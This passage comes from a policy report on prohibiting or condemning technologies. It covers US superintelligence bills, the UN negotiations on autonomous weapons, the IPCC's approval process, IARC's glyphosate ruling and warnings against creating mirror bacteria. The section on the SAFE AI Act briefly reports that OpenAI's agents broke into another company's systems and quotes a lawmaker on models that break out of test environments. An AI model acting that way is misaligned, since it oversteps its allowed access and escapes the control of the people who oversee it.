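The SAFE AI Act is the first of these bills to deal directly with the speed of progress. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models improve or on the resources they put into developing them. CAISI could also require companies to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI without people.

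The draft is very different from NIST's voluntary framework, which lets each company choose its own limits, but it doesn't classify superintelligence as harmful either. It would allow an agency to limit growth but not require it to, and it sets no level at which development must stop. A regulator friendly to the industry could accept very generous limits. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues call "a very, very long wait" given how fast AI is advancing.

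The bill has support in both parties despite its limits on growth. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy, a Republican, stresses clear rules, outside checks and room for states like Utah to set their own safeguards. By contrast, the revised FRONTIER Act is weaker but no longer has a formal Republican sponsor. However, one Republican's support does not give the bill a majority, and none of these bills has become law.

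Naming superintelligence seems to have been politically harder. Sanders and Casar come from the left of Congress, and even some AI safety campaigners did not fully support them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the two "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but called for "a more measured approach." He did not oppose limits in general, since earlier that month he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi.

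The Statement probably had limited influence on Congress. Nearly a year passed between its publication and the first bill to ban superintelligence, and in that time OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. When announcing the SAFE AI Act, Jacobs mentioned models that "break out of test environments", and Beyer mentioned recent incidents and warnings from experts. The campaigners may have made the idea of a prohibition familiar, but the incidents probably did more to create demand for legislation.

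### What the public wants

The Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside its Statement. The poll, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025, found that 64% agreed with a prohibition of some kind and 5% supported the status quo, which the question described unattractively as fast, unregulated development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz repeated these figures in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The 64% includes both people who thought that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable and people who thought that nobody should ever develop it. The figure therefore fits the Statement quite well, but it can't show how many people would support the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill.

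More people are concerned about AI than support a ban. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll of Americans in which 91% thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. More than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Someone who wants only better testing, or an age limit for chatbots, could give all these answers. Hashim and colleagues mention another poll, which found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown. A slowdown is closer to the SAFE AI Act than to a prohibition because it sets no final limit.

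The two polls asked different people different questions about a year apart, so the difference between 91% and 64% does not measure how many people want guardrails but oppose a ban. Answers about superintelligence are also likely to be less stable than answers about safety rules, since most people have had little reason to think about superintelligence. Support for a ban could fall if a question mentioned China or delayed medical treatments, or rise after another incident. A politician who cites the 91% as support for banning superintelligence is counting many people who asked only for safety rules.

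## Autonomous weapons: naming a technology where every state can block

International officials have condemned lethal autonomous weapons more openly than any other kind of AI. Since 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the head of the Red Cross have asked governments to prohibit some of these weapons by treaty. Governments have discussed the weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a convention whose members decide by consensus. In November 2026 they agreed to work on a text for two more years, without settling whether it will be binding.

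### How the convention works

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework that lets states attach protocols on particular weapons. One of its five protocols, from 1995, bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. According to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), 128 countries have ratified the convention, and any one of them can block an agreement.

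The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and others blocked progress towards binding rules at the Sixth Review Conference, after eight years of work. In November 2023, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), the parties asked a Group of Governmental Experts to agree by consensus on the elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature". Supporters and opponents of a treaty could both accept that wording because it committed neither side to anything. The experts then spent three years drafting rules without knowing whether they would be binding or voluntary.

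### What the Secretary-General and the Red Cross condemned

The UN's scientific panel may not discuss military AI, but Secretary-General António Guterres may. In 2023 he called on states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, with both prohibitions and regulations. That October he made a joint appeal with the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). They renewed it in stronger terms in August 2026, writing, "We are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", by which they meant "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" (The Brussels Times, *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

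The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) makes the basic objection that the people who use such a weapon probably won't know who or what it will strike, or when and where. The organisation's lawyers make a more detailed case in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). They find it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which weapons that target people autonomously would not risk breaking the law, because the law protects wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. They also expect police forces, armed groups and criminals to get hold of such weapons.

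The ICRC needs the trust of all sides in a war, so it risks more than most bodies by passing judgment. It condemns a type of weapon rather than the governments that make it, which probably limits the loss of trust.

### Two tiers

Guterres and the ICRC want to ban only some autonomous weapons. Most supporters of a treaty favour a "two-tier" approach, in which states would prohibit weapons that nobody can use lawfully or keep under human control, and regulate the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long they operate.

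Which weapons are named then depends on the definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working draft, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The ICRC describes them as weapons that "select and apply force to targets", which leaves out identification. That broader wording arguably covers an ordinary landmine, which strikes whoever steps on it without identifying anyone.

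A weapon's tier also depends on wording. Suppose an army sends a drone to patrol the strip between two front lines for an hour and fire at anyone carrying a rifle. The experts' draft of July 2026 prohibited the use of autonomous weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. A commander who knew that no civilians were in the strip could argue that the drone passed this test and belonged in the regulated tier. The ICRC wanted to add a ban on weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which would put the drone in the prohibited tier even if no civilians were there. The drone might still fire on a soldier who was carrying a rifle while trying to surrender.

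The table applies both texts to some variations on this example.

| What the drone does | July 2026 draft | With the ICRC's additions |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tanks in a small area for an hour | Regulated | Regulated |
| Attacks a civilian bus that is carrying soldiers | Regulated | Prohibited |
| Attacks people carrying rifles | Regulated, if its effects can be anticipated and limited | Prohibited |
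| Roams so widely that nobody can predict what it will hit | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Finds targets, but waits for a soldier to approve each strike | Not an autonomous weapon | Not an autonomous weapon |

The table includes the bus because the ICRC also proposed restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A bus is a lawful target only while soldiers are using it, and they may have got off before the drone arrives.

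The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would apply to anyone who develops them as well as anyone who uses them, so the ICRC was asking states to condemn a development path. The July draft's test of effects condemned only certain uses of such weapons.

### Fifteen hours in September

The experts' text did not gain the ICRC's additions, and it lost some of its existing safeguards. On the last day of talks in September, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). They removed a provision on ethics, the requirement that autonomous weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", and a rule that people review AI-chosen targets before an attack. UN staff had switched off the cameras and civil society observers had left. Xinhua adds that the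 United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and that smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

The experts adopted the revised report by consensus on 4 September. Governments discussed it a week later at a preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The Dutch chair of the expert group called the agreed elements "a monumental result", and the United States said it was proud of them. Austria said the outcome was "quite below our expectations" and complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

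The consensus rule gave every state a veto, but the veto was more useful to a state that had a large legal team and didn't need an agreement. Austria wanted a text badly enough to accept a weak one. Russia saw no convincing argument for any new restrictions, so it had little to lose if the talks failed.

### Why an American commission refused to back a ban

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had argued more fully against prohibition in its *Final Report* of 2021. The US Congress created the commission in 2018 to advise on AI and defence, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it. It could have recommended a ban but declined to support one.

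The commissioners thought that armies could use autonomous weapons lawfully if engineers had designed and tested them properly and a human commander had authorised their use. They also doubted that states could agree on a definition or check whether others were obeying a ban. The drone in the last row of the table shows why checking is difficult. A software update could remove the step where a soldier approves each strike, and the drone would look the same to an inspector before and after. The commissioners also expected that Russia and China would not obey a ban, so it would mainly restrain the United States and its allies.

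The commissioners' point about verification is sound, but it is a weaker argument against a ban than they wanted. The ban on blinding lasers has no inspections, yet the United States, Russia and China have all joined it. Much of the law of war depends instead on soldiers' training, military lawyers, fear of retaliation and the risk of exposure. A better reason to doubt a ban on autonomous weapons is that armies want them far more than they wanted blinding lasers. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, concludes that innovation, military advantage and great-power status seem to matter most to states in these talks.

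The commission did support one narrow limit. It wanted the United States to affirm that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The United States and China have since accepted that principle, although it is no easier to verify than a ban on autonomous drones. Neither country would gain much by abandoning the principle, and the danger of a mistake is obvious to both.

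### How the Seventh Review Conference ended

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states start negotiating a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough.

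*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, so he is not neutral, but the changes he reports fit the final outcome. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday night the proposal's supporters gave up first a "protocol", then a "presumption of a protocol", and finally any promise that the result would be binding.

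At about two in the morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the other phrase was gone. The expert group now has until 2028 to produce a text, and states will then decide whether to make it a binding protocol.

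The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be seen less positively. ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. In 2023 states agreed to formulate elements of an instrument, and in 2026 they agreed to elaborate the instrument itself, which is some progress. But Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, when he leaves office, and states had not even agreed to negotiate one.

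China's position is less clear than those of the other two powers. At the September meeting, it said only that it wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone. Because Russia was objecting, China did not need to say more.

### Where nobody has a veto

States that wanted to condemn autonomous weapons could also do so in the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority but cannot bind its members. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject in 2023, and in December 2024 it voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold informal talks in New York, according to Klare, in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. In November 2025 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, passed another resolution by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). That resolution called on the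 Geneva experts to finish their work with a view to future negotiations. In 2026 Stop Killer Robots reported support from 163 states.

These majorities are huge, but most of the states in them sacrificed very little by voting in favour. A government with no autonomous weapons programme gives up nothing by voting for a resolution. The majorities have barely changed since 2024, so supporters seem to have won over nearly everyone they could.

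The convention allows negotiations to start without consensus. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol, and the Secretary-General must convene a conference if a majority of the parties agree (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). A majority is 65 states, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 as supportive of negotiations or open to them. Panama suggested exploring this option in September. Some of the 98 might still refuse to negotiate without Russia and the United States. South Africa, for instance, wanted a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the subject to another forum.

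Campaigners against landmines faced the same problem in the 1990s, and sympathetic governments negotiated a treaty outside the convention. Most countries joined it, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Several of Russia's neighbours have left since 2025 because they want mines for their defence. A treaty without the main military powers can stigmatise a weapon for decades, but its members may reconsider when one of those powers threatens them.

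### What naming achieved without a treaty

Supporters of a treaty did get some agreed language. For the first time, the parties share a description of a lethal autonomous weapon, which the United States singled out as an advance. France said the experts' report confirms the division between prohibitions and regulations. The report also requires human judgement and control, though states interpret this differently. Russia thinks each state should decide what form control takes. Türkiye stated that the references to control "do not establish new legal standards", according to the United Nations transcript.

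A national policy that changed is harder to find. The Pentagon has had a directive on autonomous weapons since 2012, before the Geneva talks began. Xinhua reports that several provisions of the 2023 version resembled those that American diplomats helped delete from the UN text in September. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but the government had not published the update by late September. If the new version drops the same provisions, the United States will have moved away from the campaigners' position while the talks continued.

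The condemnation also did not keep autonomous weapons out of combat. According to the Associated Press, activists say armies have in a few cases used drones that strike targets independently, though not yet on a large scale. Stigma may have delayed wider use, but poor reliability would have had the same effect, and nobody has measured their effects separately.

The convention is losing credibility because its members cannot reach a verdict on autonomous weapons. Pakistan told the conference that the convention's credibility depended on what it decided, and Løvold concluded afterwards that states serious about the problem would have to address it outside the convention.

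### Did naming drive the powers away?

Sceptics think campaigners made agreement harder by asking for a ban. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) argues that "ban or bust" language defines success too narrowly and hides points on which states might already agree. India objects to the condemnation itself. It told the September meeting that "stigmatization of emerging technologies should be avoided" and that new rules should not impede legitimate research. These objections lead easily to the claim that the leading military powers would have accepted useful rules if nobody had called their weapons unacceptable. The last night in Geneva gives this claim some support, because Russia accepted the mandate only after the words "prohibitions and restrictions" were removed.

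Yet Russia also rejected the word "negotiate", which doesn't imply that the weapons are harmful. In September it joined the United States in deleting a requirement that weapons work predictably and reliably. Even a general who doesn't want to ban autonomous weapons might want that requirement, since an unreliable weapon can kill the soldiers who launch it. Both governments apparently resisted outside rules of any kind, so softer wording would probably not have changed their minds.

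Talks that condemned no particular weapon have not fared much better. Since 2023, the REAIM summits on responsible military AI have produced non-binding texts. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the 2024 text, but China did not. At the next summit, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The American signature in 2024 is the best evidence for the sceptics, since it shows that a major power would accept a mild, voluntary text. But such a text would not have stopped anyone from building the drone that fires at people carrying rifles, the weapon Guterres and the ICRC most wanted to prevent.

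## Outside AI: fossil fuels, carcinogens and mirror bacteria

Like decisions in the weapons talks, the most widely read reports on climate change, the summaries from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), need the consent of every government. The scientists who write them recommend no policy. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, names substances that cause cancer but doesn't tell governments what to do about them. In December 2024 a group of scientists went further than either body and said that nobody should create mirror bacteria, probably at least ten years before anyone would be able to.

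### How governments approve a climate summary

The IPCC has 195 member countries and does no research of its own (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). Hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess thousands of published papers. They intend their reports to be "policy relevant but not policy prescriptive", a rule the UN's AI panel later borrowed.

A full assessment runs to thousands of pages, so most officials and journalists rely on the Summary for Policymakers. Its sentences and figures end up in ministers' speeches, news stories and climate negotiations, according to *The Politics of Approval*. Governments therefore check the summary much more closely than the chapters. They only "accept" the chapters, meaning they agree, without discussing each line, that the chapters present "a comprehensive, objective and balanced view" (IPCC, 2024).

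To approve the summary, delegates and authors go through it line by line until nobody objects. A delegate can ask for a weaker verb, a footnote or a deletion. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the chapters, so a government can't easily insert something false. A government can more easily get a true sentence removed, because a shorter summary can still be accurate. After the session, the authors may have to adjust the chapters to match the approved summary.

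De Pryck writes in *Governmental Approval* that approval makes member states active participants and creates "ownership" of the content. A minister whose delegation agreed to every sentence can't easily dismiss the summary as alarmist.

### The sentence about fossil fuels

When governments met in March 2023 to approve the summary of the IPCC's latest synthesis report, Finland wanted it to identify fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected, and the published summary doesn't include that statement. This account comes from the climate journalist Ajit Niranjan, quoted in EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, which also blames the United States and China for weakening the summary. It doesn't include the IPCC authors' views on Finland's wording.

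The rule against prescribing policy can't explain the omission, because stating what causes warming isn't a policy recommendation. Saudi diplomats have long preferred to talk about emissions without mentioning fuels. The respectable version of their argument is the case for technology-neutral regulation, which is weak here because burning fossil fuels produces most of the emissions and companies capture only a tiny fraction of them. Its supporting points are that cattle, cement and deforestation also warm the planet, and that a power station that captured all its carbon dioxide would do much less harm to the climate.

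The approved summary still contained a finding awkward for oil producers. If existing fossil fuel infrastructure keeps running without further measures to cut its emissions, it will emit too much carbon dioxide for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The summary doesn't recommend closing power stations, but a reader who wants to meet the target can infer that. In December of the same year, governments at the UN climate conference in Dubai, including Saudi Arabia's, agreed by consensus to call for "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". Their decision named the path that the scientists' summary had not, but it contains no means of enforcement.

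### Whether a climate report can be neutral

The IPCC's official wording is not consistent. Its procedures (IPCC 2018) define the Summary for Policymakers as "policy-relevant but policy-neutral", and neutrality is a stricter standard than not prescribing policy. For example, a doctor who tells a patient that smoking will probably kill him isn't neutral about smoking, even if she doesn't tell him to quit.

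The philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown consider the IPCC's claim to neutrality extremely misleading, and think misunderstandings of it have damaged the IPCC's work and image. *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, a review of research on the subject, draws on them to describe the IPCC as telling governments that they need to respond to climate change, but leaving them to choose among several possible responses. On that description, the IPCC has already judged that governments shouldn't ignore climate change. Havstad and Brown don't want it to drop neutrality altogether, because they think a more careful reading of the word is defensible.

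The economist Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions, has tried to show how scientists can be useful without prescribing policy. In *Cartography of pathways*, Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) draw on the philosopher John Dewey, who held that people can judge a goal only once they know what the means of reaching it will do. They therefore reject the idea that politicians choose the goals and scientists then find the best means.

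Edenhofer and Kowarsch want scientists to map several pathways to a policy goal, including the side effects, and leave the choice to politicians. Suppose a government wants to limit warming to 1.5°C. Scientists find that it could rely on crops grown for fuel, which would raise food prices, or on nuclear power, or on people flying and driving much less. The government might then decide that it cares less about 1.5°C than it thought, or more about cheap food. Edenhofer and Kowarsch's proposal resembles Pielke's honest broker, except that the goal can also be revised.

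Havstad and Brown object that scientists cannot hand over all the value judgements in this way, because there are too many of them. Scientists must decide which pathways to include, how to count harm to future generations, and how much evidence to require for each claim. Even with only 20 such decisions and two options for each, covering every combination would take 2²⁰ maps, or about a million. In practice, the scientists make most of the decisions themselves. The objection is correct, but it doesn't make the maps useless, because a map with five routes leaves a government more choice than a map with one, provided the scientists explain how they picked the five.

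Even a perfect map may not change any laws. Brown and Havstad, in *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy*, attribute the severe and lasting mismatch between climate science and climate legislation to a failure to respect the trade-off between authority and autonomy. Roughly, scientists can't expect society to defer to them unless they accept some outside say in how they work. Line-by-line approval is one way of accepting it, and Finland's missing sentence is an example of what can be lost as a result.

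### An office that made no recommendations

Neutrality has not kept every government in the IPCC. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave it, along with dozens of other international bodies. Thirty years earlier, Congress closed its own neutral adviser, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it had created in 1972 to give early warning of the benefits and harms new technologies might bring. Over two decades the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. A full study took 18 months on average and compared the likely effects of different policies, but the Foundation for American Innovation notes that the office did not recommend any. Leary (1995), in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, described it as widely praised for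 impartial advice. The Republicans who had won Congress in 1994 wanted to reduce spending and thought other congressional staff could take over many of its duties, so it closed on 30 September 1995. The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress* describes the closure as abrupt and says it left Congress without a body dedicated to such advice. Neutrality had earned the office respect but perhaps few allies, since closing it did not require anyone to give up a policy they favoured, though an office that took sides might have closed sooner.

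### How IARC classified glyphosate

Glyphosate is the weedkiller in Roundup, which the American company Monsanto introduced in the 1970s. In March 2015, 17 experts from 11 countries met at IARC for eight days to review glyphosate and four other pesticides. They classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans", or Group 2A (IARC, 2015). That is the second-highest group, below substances that certainly cause cancer and above those that possibly do.

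IARC groups possible carcinogens by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer, not by the size of the danger. So it lists processed meat in the same group as tobacco smoke, although smoking kills far more people.

The experts judged the evidence in humans "limited". Some studies had found more non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, among people who worked with glyphosate, but a very large study of American farmers found no link, as Scientific American's *Widely Used Herbicide Linked to Cancer* reported. The evidence in laboratory animals was "sufficient", because mice and rats had developed tumours. There were also signs that glyphosate damages the DNA of human cells. Kathryn Guyton, a toxicologist at IARC, explained that limited evidence in humans and sufficient evidence in animals put a substance in Group 2A. The experts used judgement to grade the evidence, but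 a published rule largely determined the classification.

IARC's classification is a hazard finding. Aaron Blair, who chaired the experts, told Alabama Public Radio (2015) that they ask whether a substance could cause damage "in some circumstance, at some level of exposure". IARC leaves it to others to assess risk, including how often people encounter those circumstances.

Some invented numbers show how much a hazard finding leaves out. Suppose 20 people in every 1,000 develop a certain cancer, and that spraying a weedkiller for a living raises this to 25. A home gardener gets a hundredth of the exposure. If the harm is proportional to exposure, the gardeners' figure rises to 20.05, which is one extra case among 20,000 gardeners. The hazard finding is the same for both groups, but a government might reasonably require protective clothing for the workers and do nothing about the gardeners.

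### Why other regulators disagreed

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has repeatedly concluded that glyphosate is "not likely to be carcinogenic", as the lawyers Aidala, Burchi and Hansen note. Bayer, the German company that bought Monsanto in 2018, correctly points out that other regulators also disagree with IARC, though it has an obvious interest in saying so.

The usual explanation is that regulators assess risk and IARC assesses hazard. *What is the IARC?*, from Australia's pesticide regulator, the APVMA, gives this explanation and quotes IARC's statement that it identifies hazards "even when risks appear to be low". On this view there is no contradiction, because a substance can be capable of causing cancer and still pose little risk at the levels people are exposed to.

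That explains only part of the dispute. In November 2015 the European Food Safety Authority also assessed whether glyphosate was a carcinogenic *hazard*, and it reached the opposite conclusion to IARC, that this was unlikely. One reason is that IARC relies on publicly available studies, while regulators also use confidential studies that companies submit to get a product approved. The experts also interpreted some of the same animal tumours differently.

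Critics have exploited a weakness in each approach. The Genetic Literacy Project, a website hostile to IARC, cites a 2017 Reuters report that Blair had known of unpublished data showing no link between glyphosate and cancer. Blair agreed that the data would have made IARC less likely to classify glyphosate as "probably" carcinogenic. The experts followed IARC's rules in excluding unpublished findings, and may have reached a worse answer as a result. Regulators depend on companies to be honest. In 2025 a journal retracted an influential review from 2000 that had found glyphosate safe, partly because Monsanto employees appeared to have helped write it without being named as authors.

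### Congress, juries and the Supreme Court

IARC came under political pressure even though it had given no advice. In 2016 Jason Chaffetz, chairman of the US House oversight committee, demanded that the National Institutes of Health explain its grants to IARC. Lamar Smith, chairman of the House science committee, later questioned whether American taxpayers should keep paying for IARC's evaluations, and his committee held a hearing on glyphosate in February 2018. IARC continued to classify substances. When it reviewed the sweetener aspartame in 2023, it published its hazard finding on the same day as a separate expert committee's risk assessment, which stated how much people could safely consume. This was a sensible change because journalists got both findings at once.

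Others attached the consequences that IARC had left out. In 2017 California added glyphosate to its legal list of carcinogens, which draws on IARC's findings. The listing would have required a warning on the product, but federal courts blocked the warning requirement. Thousands of people with lymphoma also sued Monsanto, often arguing that it had failed to warn them.

One of them, John Durnell, had used Roundup for two decades. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026). Monsanto appealed, arguing that federal pesticide law prevents states from demanding warnings that the EPA does not require. On 25 June 2026 the US Supreme Court agreed by seven votes to two. Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that people cannot sue over a missing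 cancer warning if the EPA has registered the pesticide and approved its label without one.

The court decided whose assessment controls the label, not whether glyphosate causes cancer. In July people were still filing new claims, and a Missouri judge had given preliminary approval to a $7.25 billion class-action settlement. Glyphosate is still sold in the United States, and in 2023 the European Union renewed its approval for ten years.

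IARC's finding had large effects for several years because juries and a state agency acted on it, even though most regulators rejected it and it contained no recommendation. The Supreme Court then greatly reduced those effects without saying that IARC was wrong.

### Scientists who warned against their own project

Many molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" components and its DNA from "right-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. It can't evolve from existing life, so it would exist only if someone built it.

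In February 2019 about 30 biologists and ethicists, none of them immunologists, met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects to the US National Science Foundation. Mirror bacteria were among their favourites. In Ornes (2026), *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, the biologist John Glass recalls that everybody thought the idea was cool. The foundation then awarded $4 million for work towards mirror cells, and public funders in China and Europe supported related projects.

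The charity Open Philanthropy had meanwhile begun funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological dangers, including mirror bacteria. In 2022 Esvelt took his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, but none could reassure him. By early 2024 a larger group was systematically trying to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity. The group included Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant.

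They published their conclusions in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), along with a separate 299-page technical report. The 38 authors included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, according to two of them in Think Global Health. They signed as individuals, so no institution had to agree on the text.

They argue that mirror bacteria might evade the immune system, which recognises invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut up for inspection by immune cells and don't reliably trigger antibodies. The immune system normally clears the bacteria that regularly enter the body through small injuries, but mirror bacteria might keep growing. In the wild, viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Some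 nutrients have no handedness, so they would feed mirror bacteria as well as they feed ordinary ones.

Adamala and colleagues also considered safeguards. Engineers could make the bacteria dependent on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but another laboratory could remove that dependence fairly easily. Mirror antibiotics could protect some patients but not the world's forests. The benefits of creating mirror bacteria seemed small, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living cell. Adamala and colleagues concluded that, unless compelling evidence shows they are wrong, mirror organisms "should not be created", even with built-in safeguards.

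On the scale used for open-weight models, this is discouragement together with a request for prohibition. Most of the evidence is indirect, since nobody can test a bacterium that doesn't exist. But the threshold for speaking is very low when the path has little to offer. If giving up mirror bacteria costs 1 and a catastrophe would cost 10,000, a chance of about one in 10,000 is enough to justify giving them up. (The numbers are invented.)

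### Who followed by 2026

The warning spread quickly among funders. Renaissance Philanthropy announced in November 2025 that it would not fund research towards mirror organisms, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has made a similar commitment. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its list of research with "potential misuse risk".

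Official advisers then called for restrictions too. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. In March 2026 the UN secretary-general's Scientific Advisory Board published a brief on mirror life. According to the UN's summary, "International guardrails should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible." Unlike the UN's AI panel, this board evidently felt free to say what governments should do. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, which includes several Chinese scientists, is preparing more detailed recommendations.

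These bodies are less independent of each other than they look. Some of the scientists who wrote the warning helped to set up a non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which provides the secretariat for the Carnegie group and asked the US National Academies to hold their workshop on mirror biology. Its funders include Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), from a Geneva foundation, says that ordinary public agencies paid for the early science, while much of the alarm has come from philanthropies and networks concerned with existential risk. These ties don't make the warning wrong, and several of its authors gave up their own research plans over it, but a minister should be careful about counting each new statement as separate confirmation.

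None of this amounts to a ban. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland in February 2026 that he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not declared a moratorium. He called it "a simple ask" not to do research aimed directly at mirror life. Sana Zakaria of the research organisation RAND Europe found that many experts thought it was too early to act, and asked what signs would show that it was time.

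### Would useful research suffer?

Adamala and colleagues expected the objection that a warning would frighten people away from harmless work, and they drew their lines accordingly.

| Activity | What they recommended |
|---|---|
| Making mirror molecules for drugs and experiments | No new restrictions |
| Building cells of ordinary handedness from scratch | Most of this work should continue |
| Buying the components of mirror DNA | Consider monitoring purchases |
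| Making a complete mirror genome or full set of mirror proteins | Prevent it |
| Research that aims to create mirror bacteria | Do not permit or fund it |

The last row hardly affects researchers, because nobody is known to be working on mirror bacteria. Work that falls between mirror molecules and mirror bacteria is harder to judge. The recommendations do not mention mirror ribosomes, for example. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that assemble proteins, and a mirror version could produce mirror drugs more efficiently than chemists can. It would also be a large step towards a mirror cell, and Adamala herself would stop there. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, wants to continue. He argues that such machinery is far from being a living organism, and that it is "crucial" not to confuse the two.

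Fady would prefer that nobody made mirror ribosomes, but he could accept them if nobody ever put one into a cell. A promise not to do that, however, binds only the people who make it. Ireland (2026) explains in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that the danger comes from progress in two fields that are each useful on their own, mirror chemistry and the construction of ordinary cells. Someone else could combine the results later.

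Other scientists doubt the danger itself. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas told Scientific American (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" in nature, and he was not convinced that raising an alarm so early helps. Critics also point out that some sugars on the surface of cells already exist in both mirror-image forms and the immune system can recognise both. Fady wants laboratories to test whether immune cells notice mirror molecules, which would not require building anything dangerous. The results could weaken either the case for a moratorium or the sceptics' objections.

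Funders have abandoned or scaled back some of the earlier projects, but it is hard to tell how much useful chemistry was lost with them, because young researchers who choose another subject don't appear in any statistics.

### How far the comparisons hold for AI

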